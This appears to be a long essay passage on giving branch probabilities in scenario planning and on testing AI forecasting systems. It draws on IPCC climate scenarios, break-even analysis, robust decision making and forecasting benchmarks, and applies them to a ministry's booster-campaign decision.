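The longest argument about whether to give scenarios probabilities began in 2000, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". It then used them to project warming of 1.4–5.8°C over the century, without indicating which part of that range was more likely.

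The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to presenting emissions scenarios without probabilities. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of the dispute, he and others expected users to pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Yet some high-emission scenarios combined fast growth in income per person with fast population growth, which looked less likely than other combinations. Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Their side also argued that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass the IPCC's review.

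Within months, Schneider was proved right about at least some users. One team of climate modellers treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely and arrived at a range of 1.7–4.9°C. Treating them as equally likely is strange, because the number of scenarios of each kind depends on what their designers found interesting.

The ministry's table shows how much this can matter. If the ministry deletes the 30% and an official treats the two columns as equally likely, she is working with a 50% chance of a variant. If someone then splits the variant column into "moderate variant" and "severe variant", that chance rises to 67%, although nobody has learned anything about the virus. At 30%, the broad policy cuts the risk of overload by 18 percentage points, which is below the 20 that ministers wanted. At 50% it just reaches 20, and at 67% it reaches about 22 (if the two new columns average out to the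 old one), so she would recommend the broad policy because of how the table is laid out.

It is unclear how often officials treat unweighted scenarios as equally likely. There seems to be no experiment that gives policymakers such scenarios and measures the odds they then act on. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, suggests that scenario planning may be among the foresight tools most in need of a better empirical basis. Some readers may not form odds at all. *Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment* cites a field study in which executives, instead of estimating probabilities, built scenarios from arbitrary features of their own situations and let their reactions guide their choices. These executives did not assume equal odds, as critics of unweighted scenarios fear, or keep an open mind, as supporters hope.

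The best-documented misreading is of a later climate scenario, RCP8.5. Its creators chose it in 2011 to represent very high emissions, at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, they stated that they attached no likelihood or preference to any scenario in the set. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the most likely future without new policies. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

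Treating RCP8.5 as the baseline distorts estimates of what policy has achieved. Hausfather and his co-authors put warming by 2100 at about 2.8°C in a new medium scenario based on current policies, against an average of about 3.5°C in the older no-policy scenarios. By that comparison, progress in policy and technology has cut projected warming by about 0.7°C. With RCP8.5 as the baseline, the figure would be 1.7°C. Nobody can observe the world without those policies, so observed warming can't show that the larger figure is wrong.

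In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill et al., 2026) set out the next generation of scenarios and called RCP8.5's emissions implausible, given cheap renewables, climate policy and recent trends. President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" People treated RCP8.5 as a good forecast and later as a failed one, even though its developers had refused to give it a likelihood.

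Labelling RCP8.5 "90th percentile" on every chart might have helped, because it would have been much harder to call the scenario the most likely outcome. The label ranks a scenario among those that modellers happened to publish, so it is not the same as a 10% chance of anything worse. The scenario could still have been useful with a low probability attached. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* accepts that such high emissions are unlikely but still supports using the scenario to model climate impacts, particularly local ones. Someone designing a flood wall, for example, has good reason to look at the bad case.

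Van Vuuren and his co-authors still decline to give probabilities, arguing that the available methods rely on subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. That is a fair description. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), for example, infer the chances of future climate policies from economists' estimates of the damage carbon does, then adjust for governments' tendency to do less than economists recommend. But the ScenarioMIP team has made probability judgements too. It requires every scenario to be plausible, which it defines as having a non-negligible likelihood, and it expects the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. Anyone who chooses which futures to include has to make judgements like these, so the remaining question is how much to tell the reader about them.

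### Break-even values

The argument that nobody knows the odds is strong for emissions in 2100 but weak for a variant by December. The ministry's variant question has a yes-or-no answer and a fixed date, and the best AI systems now forecast questions like that about as well as the best human forecasters.

Honest forecasters may still disagree. Suppose several AI systems and a panel of virologists give estimates from 10% to 50%. The system could report the whole range, which lets decision-makers apply their own views on precaution, an advantage noted in the IPCC's summary. Whether the range is narrow enough to guide a decision depends on what the campaign costs.

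The broad policy cuts the risk of overload by 25 points if the variant comes and by 15 if it doesn't. If the variant's probability is v, the average cut in percentage points is:

25v + 15(1 − v) = 15 + 10v

Suppose a cheaper vaccine leads ministers to regard the campaign's cost as equivalent to 17 points of risk instead of 20. The campaign is then worthwhile if 15 + 10v is more than 17, so v has to exceed 20%. This is the break-even value, the branch probability at which the two policies are equally good. In general, if the cost is C and the benefit is B₁ with the variant and B₀ without it, the break-even value is (C − B₀) / (B₁ − B₀).

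| Cost of the broad campaign | Break-even chance of a variant | Best policy if the chance is between 10% and 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 points | None: the benefit is always at least 15 | Broad |
| 17 points | 20% | Depends on the chance |
| 22 points | 70% | Targeted |
| 26 points | None: the benefit is never above 25 | Targeted |

At a cost of 12 points, the decision is the same whatever the variant's probability. At 22 points, a high enough probability would justify the broad campaign, but nobody's estimate is that high. The range of estimates leaves the choice open only at 17 points. Even then, a virologist who says 25% and another who says 50% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates are above the 20% threshold.

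Judging whether a probability is above 20% is also easier than estimating it. An official can't avoid this judgement by refusing to think about probabilities. If she cares about average results and gives up 17 points to choose the broad campaign, she is acting as if the chance of a variant were at least 20%.

Break-even values can look more reliable than they are, though, because they depend on the estimates within the branches. If the campaign cut the risk without a variant by 13 points instead of 15, the average cut would be 13 + 12v and the break-even value would rise from 20% to 33%. An official who trusted the 30% estimate would then have to switch to the targeted policy because of a two-point change in an undisputed estimate. An AI system should therefore recalculate the break-even value across the plausible range of each estimate and tell officials if the value crosses the branch probability.

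### Robust decision making

With many uncertainties and many possible policies, a single break-even value is no longer enough. Robust decision making is a way of choosing a policy that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, recommend it for "deep uncertainty", where decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. (This is the same Nakicenovic who had opposed guessing at likelihoods three years earlier.)

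Analysts usually settle the probabilities first and then rank the policies. Robust decision making starts with the policies:

1. A computer generates a large number of plausible futures and tries each policy in all of them.
2. Analysts look for a policy that performs well compared with the alternatives in most of those futures.
3. They find out what the futures in which it performs badly have in common.
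4. They look for cheap ways to hedge against those futures.
5. They work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

The last step is a break-even calculation. In Lempert and colleagues' climate example, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chance of drastic damage and the chance of high climate variability. Policymakers could therefore look at a single chart with those two probabilities on its axes and a shaded area where the proposed policy was best. They didn't have to agree on a probability for every input to the model.

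The ministry has only two futures to consider, so we can do this by hand. In the table, we add the 17-point cost to the chance of overload, so lower totals are better. We also include a hedge, which is to start with the over-65s and extend the offer to everyone if the variant appears. We suppose that the late start would lose 4 of the 25 points of benefit, leaving a 54% chance of overload.

| | Variant | No variant | Worst shortfall against the best policy |
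| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 50 + 17 = 67 | 10 + 17 = 27 | 2 (no variant) |
| Targeted | 75 | 25 | 8 (variant) |
| Targeted, extended if needed | 54 + 17 = 71 | 25 | 4 (variant) |

One common test of robustness is to choose the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest, which here is the broad campaign. The test requires no branch probabilities, but this means the choice would still be the broad campaign if the variant had a 1% chance of arriving, when the campaign would almost certainly produce a net loss of 2 points.

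With a 30% chance of a variant, the average shortfall is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points for the broad campaign, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the hedge and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for the plain targeted policy, so the hedge is slightly better than the broad campaign. With the hedge available, the broad campaign is the best option only if the chance of a variant is above 33%, compared with 20% without the hedge. The break-even value depends on which options are compared, which is another reason for the system to look for hedges before it reports one.

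Lempert and colleagues concede that their approach is in many respects more subjective than the usual one. Analysts still choose the models, the ranges and the policies to test, and a critic should ask which plausible ones they left out. They also accept that the usual approach is probably more useful when science can define the problem well or there are few opportunities to hedge. A booster decision for one winter is fairly close to that, but a national AI strategy for 2030 is not, so searching for the strategy's weaknesses is likely to be more useful than inventing odds.

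### Weights from a separate forecast

Another way to get branch probabilities is to derive them from a forecast made without the branches. Adrian and colleagues call their version Scenario Synthesis. They developed it in response to a problem with briefings at the US Federal Reserve, where staff presented scenarios without probabilities, alongside probability distributions of economic growth that had no narrative attached. A policymaker could not get the chance of a "financial-based recession" from either.

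The method has six steps:

1. Express the baseline forecast and each scenario as a probability distribution pⱼ(y) for the outcome y, such as economic growth. If a scenario has only a central figure, move the baseline's distribution so that it centres on that figure.
2. Choose a reference distribution p(y), which is somebody's best forecast of the outcome without assuming that any particular scenario happens.
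3. Combine the scenarios into a mixture, f(y) = Σ αⱼpⱼ(y), where the weights αⱼ are never negative and add up to 1.
4. Measure how well the mixture matches the reference with ∫ f(y)p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy. This is 0.5 if the two are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap.
5. Find the weights that give the best match, with a small adjustment that keeps them above zero and a rule that no scenario may outweigh the baseline.
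6. See where the mixture still fails to match the reference, then revise the scenarios and repeat.

The ministry can do a simple check of its branch estimates against a separate statistical model. Suppose the model gives a 26% chance of overload under the broad policy. The branches give 50% with the variant and 10% without it, so the weight w on the variant must satisfy 50w + 10(1 − w) = 26, which makes w 40%. For the targeted policy, the branches give 75% and 25%. If the model gives 45% for that policy, then 75w + 25(1 − w) = 45, and w is again 40%. If it gives 35% instead, w is 20%, which conflicts with the 40% from the broad policy, so either the model or one of the branch estimates must be wrong. If the model gives 60% for the broad policy, no weight will work, because even the worse branch reaches only 50%. The ministry would then have to check whether it has left out a worse branch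 or whether the model overestimates the risk.

In this example the weight is a probability, provided the model and the branches describe the same system. Adrian and colleagues prove this for scenarios that come from a single model, don't overlap and cover every possibility. They warn that otherwise a high weight means only that a scenario helps match the reference better than the others do.

Their main test uses the Fed's briefing from December 2007, the month the recession began. The baseline had output growing by 1.3%, and the most severe scenario, a "credit crunch", had it shrinking by 0.4%. They tried two reference forecasts from the time. One, from New York Fed staff, who were in daily contact with financial markets, implied a 25% chance that output would shrink. The other, a survey of professional forecasters, implied 7%. The credit crunch got a weight of 24% with the first and 1% with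 the second, so the weight depended almost entirely on which forecast they used.

The exercise was more useful for finding gaps in the scenarios. The best match was 0.430 with the New York Fed's forecast and 0.452 with the survey. The match with the Fed's forecast fell short because even the credit-crunch scenario was too mild. The actual recession was worse than any of the scenarios. Someone using the method in 2007 would have had reason to ask for a more severe scenario, but only if they had chosen the gloomier reference.

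The baseline rule also distorted the weights. With the New York Fed's forecast, the baseline and three scenarios each got 23.8%, because the rule stopped any scenario from getting more weight than the baseline. With the survey, one optimistic scenario alone matched the reference better (0.469) than the weighted set. Adrian and colleagues impose the rule to reflect the baseline's central role in the institution, and acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't require it.

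A second test, on the calmer December of 2018, matched a New York Fed reference much better, at 0.492. The baseline got 48% of the weight, a mild upside scenario 15%, two mild downside scenarios about 30% together, and a financial recession 7%. With the Fed Board's own reference, the baseline got 87% and the recession 0.3%. With the New York Fed's reference, matching inflation as well as growth raised the weight on a foreign slowdown from 17% to 38%. Weights that vary this much shouldn't appear in a briefing as the chance of a recession. Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights under each credible reference so readers can see the spread.

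An AI system could easily run this check on every set of branches, but the reference has to be produced independently. If the same system writes both the branches and the reference from the same sources, they will tend to agree even when both are wrong.

### When to give the probability

The table of costs suggests a rule. An AI system should give branch probabilities when the choice depends on them, which is when the break-even value lies inside the range of credible estimates. It should always give the break-even value, or state that there isn't one.

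If the break-even value lies outside the range, a probability can't help officials choose between the policies, and a precise one may start a pointless argument. If it lies inside, a rough probability is better than none. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers find expert probabilities most credible when these fit their own values and priorities. A minister who already wants the broad campaign, and is told only that it is worthwhile if the chance is above 20%, will probably decide that the chance is above 20%. An estimate from someone with no stake in the campaign makes it harder for her to assume the figure that suits her.

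The break-even value is worth giving even when the choice looks settled, because both the cost and the odds can change. If the price of the vaccine rises in September, or the variant turns up abroad, officials can see at once whether they need to reconsider. For a cost of 17 points and a choice between the two original policies, the briefing might read:

> The broad campaign is worth running if the chance of a new variant is above 20%. Our best estimate is 30%, but credible estimates range from 10% to 50%, so this choice could change. If the campaign's downside were 12 points of risk instead of 17, it would be worth running whatever the chance of a variant.

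Some sets of branches shouldn't have probabilities. The system shouldn't tell ministers how likely they are to choose the broad policy, since that is what they are trying to decide. It also shouldn't assign probabilities to overlapping stories like the Government Office for Science's until somebody has redefined them so that exactly one can happen. A test of an emergency plan doesn't need probabilities. In each case, the system should state in the briefing that the branches are not equally likely, because some readers will otherwise assume they are.

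Schwartz's worry still applies when the system gives a number. Officials who see "70%" above the no-variant column may not read the other one. The system could therefore withhold the probabilities until officials have written down what they would do in each branch. This would slow the briefing but keep most of what Shell's planners wanted from scenarios. Nobody seems to have tested whether it works.

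## Testing the model where every branch can be scored

The ministry will see only one of its four branches happen, so it has to test an AI system's conditional projections somewhere else. In a simulation, researchers can run both policies from the same starting point. A randomised experiment approximates this by assigning treatments by lottery, so each group's results show roughly what would have happened to the other group under the same treatment.

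### Replaying a strategy game

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game in which simple programs run rival civilisations that found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. They stop each game at turn 60 and give an AI system a report of about 300 lines on every civilisation. The system then forecasts the game up to turn 270, answering questions such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. They get the answers by continuing the game, so nobody has to wait months for them.

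For a conditional question, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change and play on from there. They choose the change without looking at how the game is going, so the outcome reflects the interventional conditional, without the confounding in the ministry's record. The two changes they tried were turning a civilisation's government into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. That is a large sum, more than the 455 gold held by the richest civilisation in their sample report.

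They then score two of a model's forecasts against the outcome of the changed game: a baseline forecast made without information about the change, and a conditional forecast made with it. The gain is how much better the conditional forecast scores than the baseline. All nine models had a positive average gain for both changes, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold (presumably on the Brier scale).

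A model might also answer differently just because a question contains the word "if". Lee and colleagues tested for this with a placebo control on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025 that wasn't among the nine. Its Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, so the wording made almost no difference to the score. When the condition was the switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

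A conditional forecast can produce a gain and still score this badly. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 20% chance of going bankrupt, and raises this to 40% when told about the republic. The civilisation stays solvent in the unchanged game and goes bankrupt in the changed one.

| | Forecast | Bankrupt? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged game, baseline forecast | 20% | No | 0.04 |
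| Changed game, baseline forecast | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Changed game, conditional forecast | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |

The gain is large, at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. But 0.36 is still nine times the score in the unchanged game, because the model moved its forecasts in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Someone who saw only the gains would mistakenly think the models were good at conditional forecasts, and someone who saw only the 0.36 would mistakenly think that hearing about the change had made the forecasts worse.

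Ministers most need to know the difference between two policies, which neither figure measures. In the ministry's example, the true chances of overload are 22% under the broad policy and 40% under the targeted one. A system that estimates 32% and 50% is 10 points too high on both but gets the 18-point difference right. A system that estimates 27% and 35% is only 5 points out on each, but its difference is 8 points, so ministers who would run the campaign only if it lowered the risk by more than 17 points would reject it. A test for policy use should therefore score the difference as well as the branches.

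Measuring an event's probability in each branch takes many replays, because a single replay shows only whether the event happened. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each game from the same start with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens, but they have not yet done so. If the true chances were 22% in one branch and 40% in the other, measuring the 18-point difference to within 4 points either way would take about 1,000 replays of each branch.

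The paper describes the conditional part of the benchmark as a demonstration, and two changes to one game are too few to rank systems. The ordinary questions were also hard for the models. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 for turn 90 to 0.264 for turn 270, which is worse than always answering 50%. Misreading the report does not explain these scores, because the models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly.

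### Conditions that nobody has tried

Governments often ask about policies that go beyond anything in their records. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasting systems can make predictions in such cases. It uses 100 series of numbers from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the system sees a history in which one or more drivers, such as a pump setting, change for a while and the series responds. The system then receives the drivers' future values and forecasts the response.

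The drivers repeat a past event exactly in half of the design and go beyond any value in the history in the other half. Varying the number of drivers, the number of past events and the lengths of the events and the history produced 37,665 tasks. The performance measure is skill, the percentage by which a system cuts the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. A skill of 50% means half the naive error, and a negative skill means the system did worse than the naive forecast.

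| | Skill on conditions seen before | Skill on new conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL (specialised forecasting model) | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost (simple machine learning) | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

The systems' skill ranged from 48% to 85% on familiar conditions and from −7% to 50% on new ones. A ministry that tested TS-ICL only on familiar conditions would think it nearly as good as the language models, but it has about half their skill on new conditions.

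New conditions were much harder to predict when several drivers changed at once. With one driver, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a skill of 75%. With five, their skill fell to 19% and 15%, and a specialised model called t0-gamma overtook them with 27%. On familiar conditions, the number of drivers made no clear difference. More past examples helped, raising Claude's skill on new conditions from 24% with one past event to 58% with 64. A health ministry may have only a handful of past booster campaigns, and its next one could combine a new vaccine, an earlier start and a wider age range.

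The drop was larger for data centres and road traffic than for power grids and water networks. In the traffic tasks, some delays grow exponentially as an input increases, while responses in the water tasks level off. If that explains the difference, extrapolation is most dangerous where effects accelerate, as they do in epidemics.

The size of the drop depends partly on the baseline. When Ashok and colleagues measured skill against linear regression instead of the naive forecast, the gap between familiar and new conditions mostly disappeared for the specialised models, because regression does so badly on new conditions. The gap remained for the language models.

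The benchmark is also cleaner than the problems a ministry deals with, which probably makes its tasks easier. Its designers set the relationships between drivers and outcomes by hand, because the simulators often misbehaved at extreme settings. Every driver matters, the effects contain no random noise, and no system tips into a new state, as a power grid does when it overloads. On the other hand, the language models were given dummy names such as "covariate_1", so they couldn't use background knowledge about traffic or pumps. A ministry would tell its system that it was forecasting, for example, hospital admissions.

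### When fast growth breaks

Epidemics grow quickly and then stop growing, often because people or governments react. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models can make worse forecasts of data that follow this pattern. They measured the rank correlation between general ability and forecast accuracy across up to 30 models at a time, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

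In their cleanest test, they simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. They gave the models 60 days of rising numbers, without labels, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. Each forecast included five percentiles for each date, including the 90th, which the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. The correlation between ability and accuracy, as measured by CRPS, was −0.62, so more capable models tended to be less accurate.

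The control series grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. There the correlation was +0.61, so more capable models did better, as expected. The correlation was also positive (+0.70) when the drop was permanent. The problem therefore requires accelerating growth before the crash.

More capable models are better at spotting exponential growth and extend it further. The upper percentiles of their forecasts rise with the curve while the lower ones hardly move, so the upper percentiles end up far too high when the trend breaks. The models often identify the possibility of a break. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a currency reform as something that could end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend. Its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

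The result also appears within one company's models, so differences between companies' models don't explain it. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 100 simulated epidemics, post-training made the long-range error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never increased the error that much on the straight-line series.

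The correlation was also negative for real data on COVID-19 (−0.54), US house prices (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59). The researchers chose these cases because the growth did break, so the results don't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Measles gives a fairer test, because Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 series, covering every suitable season in US states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models were given the first 12 weeks of cases from each season. More capable models were better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 16 weeks (−0.42) and 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Influenza showed no such reversal, perhaps because its epidemics overshoot less. The ministry should therefore worry more about a fast-spreading new variant than about ordinary flu.

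Telling the models what the data represented helped in some cases. Giving the country and start date made the correlation for COVID-19 positive (+0.39), and naming the city raised the correlation for house prices above zero. For measles, one sentence stating that the data came from a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models that could be compared. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the 12 episodes.

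A yes/no test would miss the fault. Suppose two models forecast peak demand, the ministry has 9,000 beds, and the peak turns out to be 8,000.

| | Forecast | Brier score for "above 9,000" | CRPS (thousand beds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 60% for 8,000, 40% for 12,000 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Newer model | 70% for 8,000, 30% for 60,000 | 0.09 | 4.68 |

The newer model gets a better Brier score because it gives a lower chance of exceeding capacity. That score does not depend on whether the model's bad case is 12,000 beds or 60,000. The newer model gets a worse CRPS, which counts every threshold, because it is wrong at all those up to 60,000. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts from the Freeciv game. The correlation with ability was +0.50 when they used a Brier score at one threshold and −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts by CRPS. ForecastBench could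 not have detected this because its questions are yes/no.

Which score matters depends on the decision. The newer model is better if the ministry only wants to know whether the hospitals will overflow. But if the ministry uses the bad case to decide how many emergency beds to rent, relying on the newer model could lead it to spend far too much.

Cutting every high estimate would be a mistake, because the models' upper estimates were usually too low. Averaged across the models, only 21% of measles outcomes 16 weeks ahead fell below the stated 90th percentile, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90% but had worse CRPS, which could happen if most of their estimates were somewhat low and a few were absurdly high. Some models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases on this test, while three models from the French company Mistral averaged about 400, so a few extreme forecasts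 probably account for much of the error.

In the disease tests, the models mostly ran with little or no reasoning. Giving three of the strongest models more time to reason on a sample of measles seasons barely changed their long-range scores. But the newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may do better.

### Predicting experiments on people

A booster campaign works only if people respond to it. Unlike a strategy game or a water network, a randomised experiment involves real people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, all with plans registered in advance. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to answer the survey questions in the role of many different Americans, with and without the treatment. The predicted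 effect was the difference between the two sets of answers.

Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, which matched or beat human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the research has been published in *Nature*, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author. The final version covers 469 effects on 119,330 people. It also covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

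The predictions also systematically overstated the size of the effects. A high correlation doesn't rule this out, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. A ministry needs only the ranking to choose the best of ten reminder letters, but it also needs an accurate effect size to decide whether that letter is worth its cost.

Two other tests are closer to what a ministry needs, though both used GPT-4. According to the review in *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with the model and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are differences in a treatment's effect between situations. The same review reports that Chen and colleagues got about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, which take place in everyday settings instead of surveys. *Simulating Public Opinion* apparently describes the same work,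 but gives the number of experiments as 319 and adds that accuracy was worse for studies of gender and for those outside the West. Nobody seems to have run such a test on trials of national policies.

The weakness on interactions is worrying for conditional projections, because branches are largely meant to show interactions. The broad campaign's benefit is 10 points larger with the variant than without it, and that gap is an interaction. At a cost of 17 points, the campaign breaks even if the chance of a variant is 20%. If the true gap were 5 points, the break-even chance would be 40%, and the ministry's estimate of 30% would favour the targeted policy instead.

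*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) builds its test worlds from five real events, including a US tariff dispute and the proposed TikTok ban, by replacing every name and shifting each event's dates by up to 180 days. Models forecast how each disguised event will continue, and the benchmark scores them against what really happened. The paper calls these worlds "counterfactual", but they don't test alternative policies. Testing an alternative to the tariffs, for example, would require knowing how the same period would have gone without them.

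The disguise does test whether models are forecasting or remembering. Restoring the real names and dates improved scores on the probability questions by only one point on average, so the models were probably not relying much on memory. GPT-5.5 did best, with 75 out of 100. Always answering 50% would get 50 on the probability questions. The ministry could disguise its own past winters in the same way and test a system on them, but it could only score forecasts for the policies it actually ran.

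### How far the results carry over to government

Some evidence suggests that models that forecast well in a simulator also tend to forecast well in the real world, at least on ordinary questions. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between accuracy in Freeciv and accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for Freeciv forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead, too low to distinguish from zero. No equivalent figure exists for conditional questions about national policy, because rejected policies have no outcomes to score.

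An AI system will probably forecast less accurately in the real world than in a simulation. The rival civilisations in Freeciv follow fixed rules, whereas voters, firms and opposition parties change their behaviour when a policy changes. A simulated world also contains only what its designers put in. If immunity fades too slowly in the ministry's epidemiological model, an AI system that makes the same mistake will score well when tested on it.

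A bad result on these tests should count for more than a good one, which removes only one of the reasons to distrust a system. If a system can't tell which of two policies is better in a world with stable rules and no confounding, there is little reason to trust its advice on hospital policy. A game with strange rules may be an exception, since the model might not know them.

The ministry can reduce the gap by building a test that resembles its own decision. Lee and colleagues suggest epidemiological simulators as a next step, and one could work like this:

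1. Simulate a variety of winters up to 1 October. From each one, run both policies 1,000 times.
2. Give the AI system the simulated record up to 1 October, but not the model's equations.
3. Score its probability for each branch, the difference between the policies, and the 10th and 90th percentiles of peak demand.
4. Report results separately for winters that resemble those in the record and winters that go beyond them.

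(Developers could also use such a simulator for training, but it would then be a much weaker test.)

Trials on real people are a useful supplement. Governments often test letters, text messages and appointment systems by randomly assigning people to different versions. If officials ask the AI system to predict each trial before the results are out, they will soon have a record of its accuracy on results it could not have memorised. That record will cover people's responses to a campaign, which a simulator has to assume.

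### Correcting the output before officials see it

With such a record, the ministry can correct the size of predicted effects. Suppose the ministry has run five trials of booster invitations, and the AI system predicted how much each would raise uptake.

| Trial | Predicted increase (points) | Actual increase (points) | Prediction halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
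| C | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.85, the same as in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, but the predictions are on average twice as large as the actual effects. The best-fitting line for the five trials is "actual = 0.5 × predicted", and halving the predictions cuts the average error from 4 points to 0.8. Five trials are too few to rely on, so the ministry should check the 0.5 factor on trials it did not use to calculate it. Coherence checks on the branches would not have revealed the overestimation.

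The correction applies to the difference between policies, not to the probability in a branch. Suppose that, in the ministry's epidemiological model, halving the campaign's effect on uptake also halves its effect on overload. The 18-point cut becomes 9 points, and the risk under the broad policy becomes 40 − 9 = 31%. Halving the 22% to get 11% would make the campaign look more effective when the evidence shows it is less effective. Because the campaign's cost is 17 points, the ministry should now choose the targeted policy. Even a small overstatement would change its choice, because the campaign is worth its cost only if the true effect is at least 94% of the predicted one.

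The factor also depends on which trials the ministry compares the predictions with, because published effects can themselves be too large. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a median effect, measured as a correlation, of 0.25 in original studies and 0.10 in replications by other researchers. The replications covered only positive results, so some decline was to be expected. A ministry that measured the overstatement against studies like these originals would still shrink its predictions too little. It should use trials that registered their plans in advance and reported every result.

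If there are no similar trials, a small new one can help. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when combining a model's predictions with human data makes estimates more precise, and how to divide a budget between the two. In the simplest version, the AI system predicts the effect for the whole population and for the people in the trial. If it predicts 10 points for the population and 11 for the trial, but the measured effect in the trial is 6, its trial prediction was 5 points too high. Subtracting that error from the population prediction gives a corrected estimate of 10 − 5 = 5 points.

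Further training may also improve the predictions themselves. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models further on individual answers from 210 past experiments. Their best model's predictions for entirely new studies were 36% closer to the actual answers. The ministry would still have to check whether the improved system overstates effects.

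The tails need a separate correction, and the test results should determine whether it widens or narrows them. Suppose the actual peak exceeded the stated 90th percentile in four of ten test winters, instead of about one, but was no more than 1.25 times that figure in nine of the ten. The ministry can then multiply the next 90th percentile by 1.25, raising it from 10,000 beds to 12,500. If the peaks had usually been far below the stated figure, the multiplier would be less than one. Ten winters give only a rough multiplier, so simulated winters are useful.

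The lower tail needs the same check. At the longest ranges in Freeciv, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. Short and long ranges should also have separate corrections, as should winters when cases are growing exponentially, because the measles results changed direction between two weeks and 16 weeks. No multiplier can fix a rare forecast of 60,000 beds without ruining the sensible forecasts. The system needs a hard limit for such extreme forecasts, such as the most patients the epidemiological model can produce if nobody takes any precautions.

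Finally, the system should mark every branch that goes beyond past experience. It can list the lowest and highest past value of each driver and count how many the branch exceeds. It should also mark new combinations of familiar conditions, such as a universal offer and a new variant that have each occurred but never in the same winter. WhatIf-Bench doesn't test these, because its new conditions push every driver beyond its past range. A warning is most useful if it states how the system did in comparable tests:

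> This branch offers boosters to everyone aged 18 or over, but no past campaign included anyone under 50. In simulated winters this far beyond the record, the system's estimates of a campaign's benefit were off by 12 points on average, compared with 4 points in simulated winters similar to those on record.

On the original estimates, the broad campaign's benefit exceeds its cost by one point. With an average error of 12 points, the system's estimates can't show which policy is better, and ministers should read this in the briefing before they see the 22% and the 40%.

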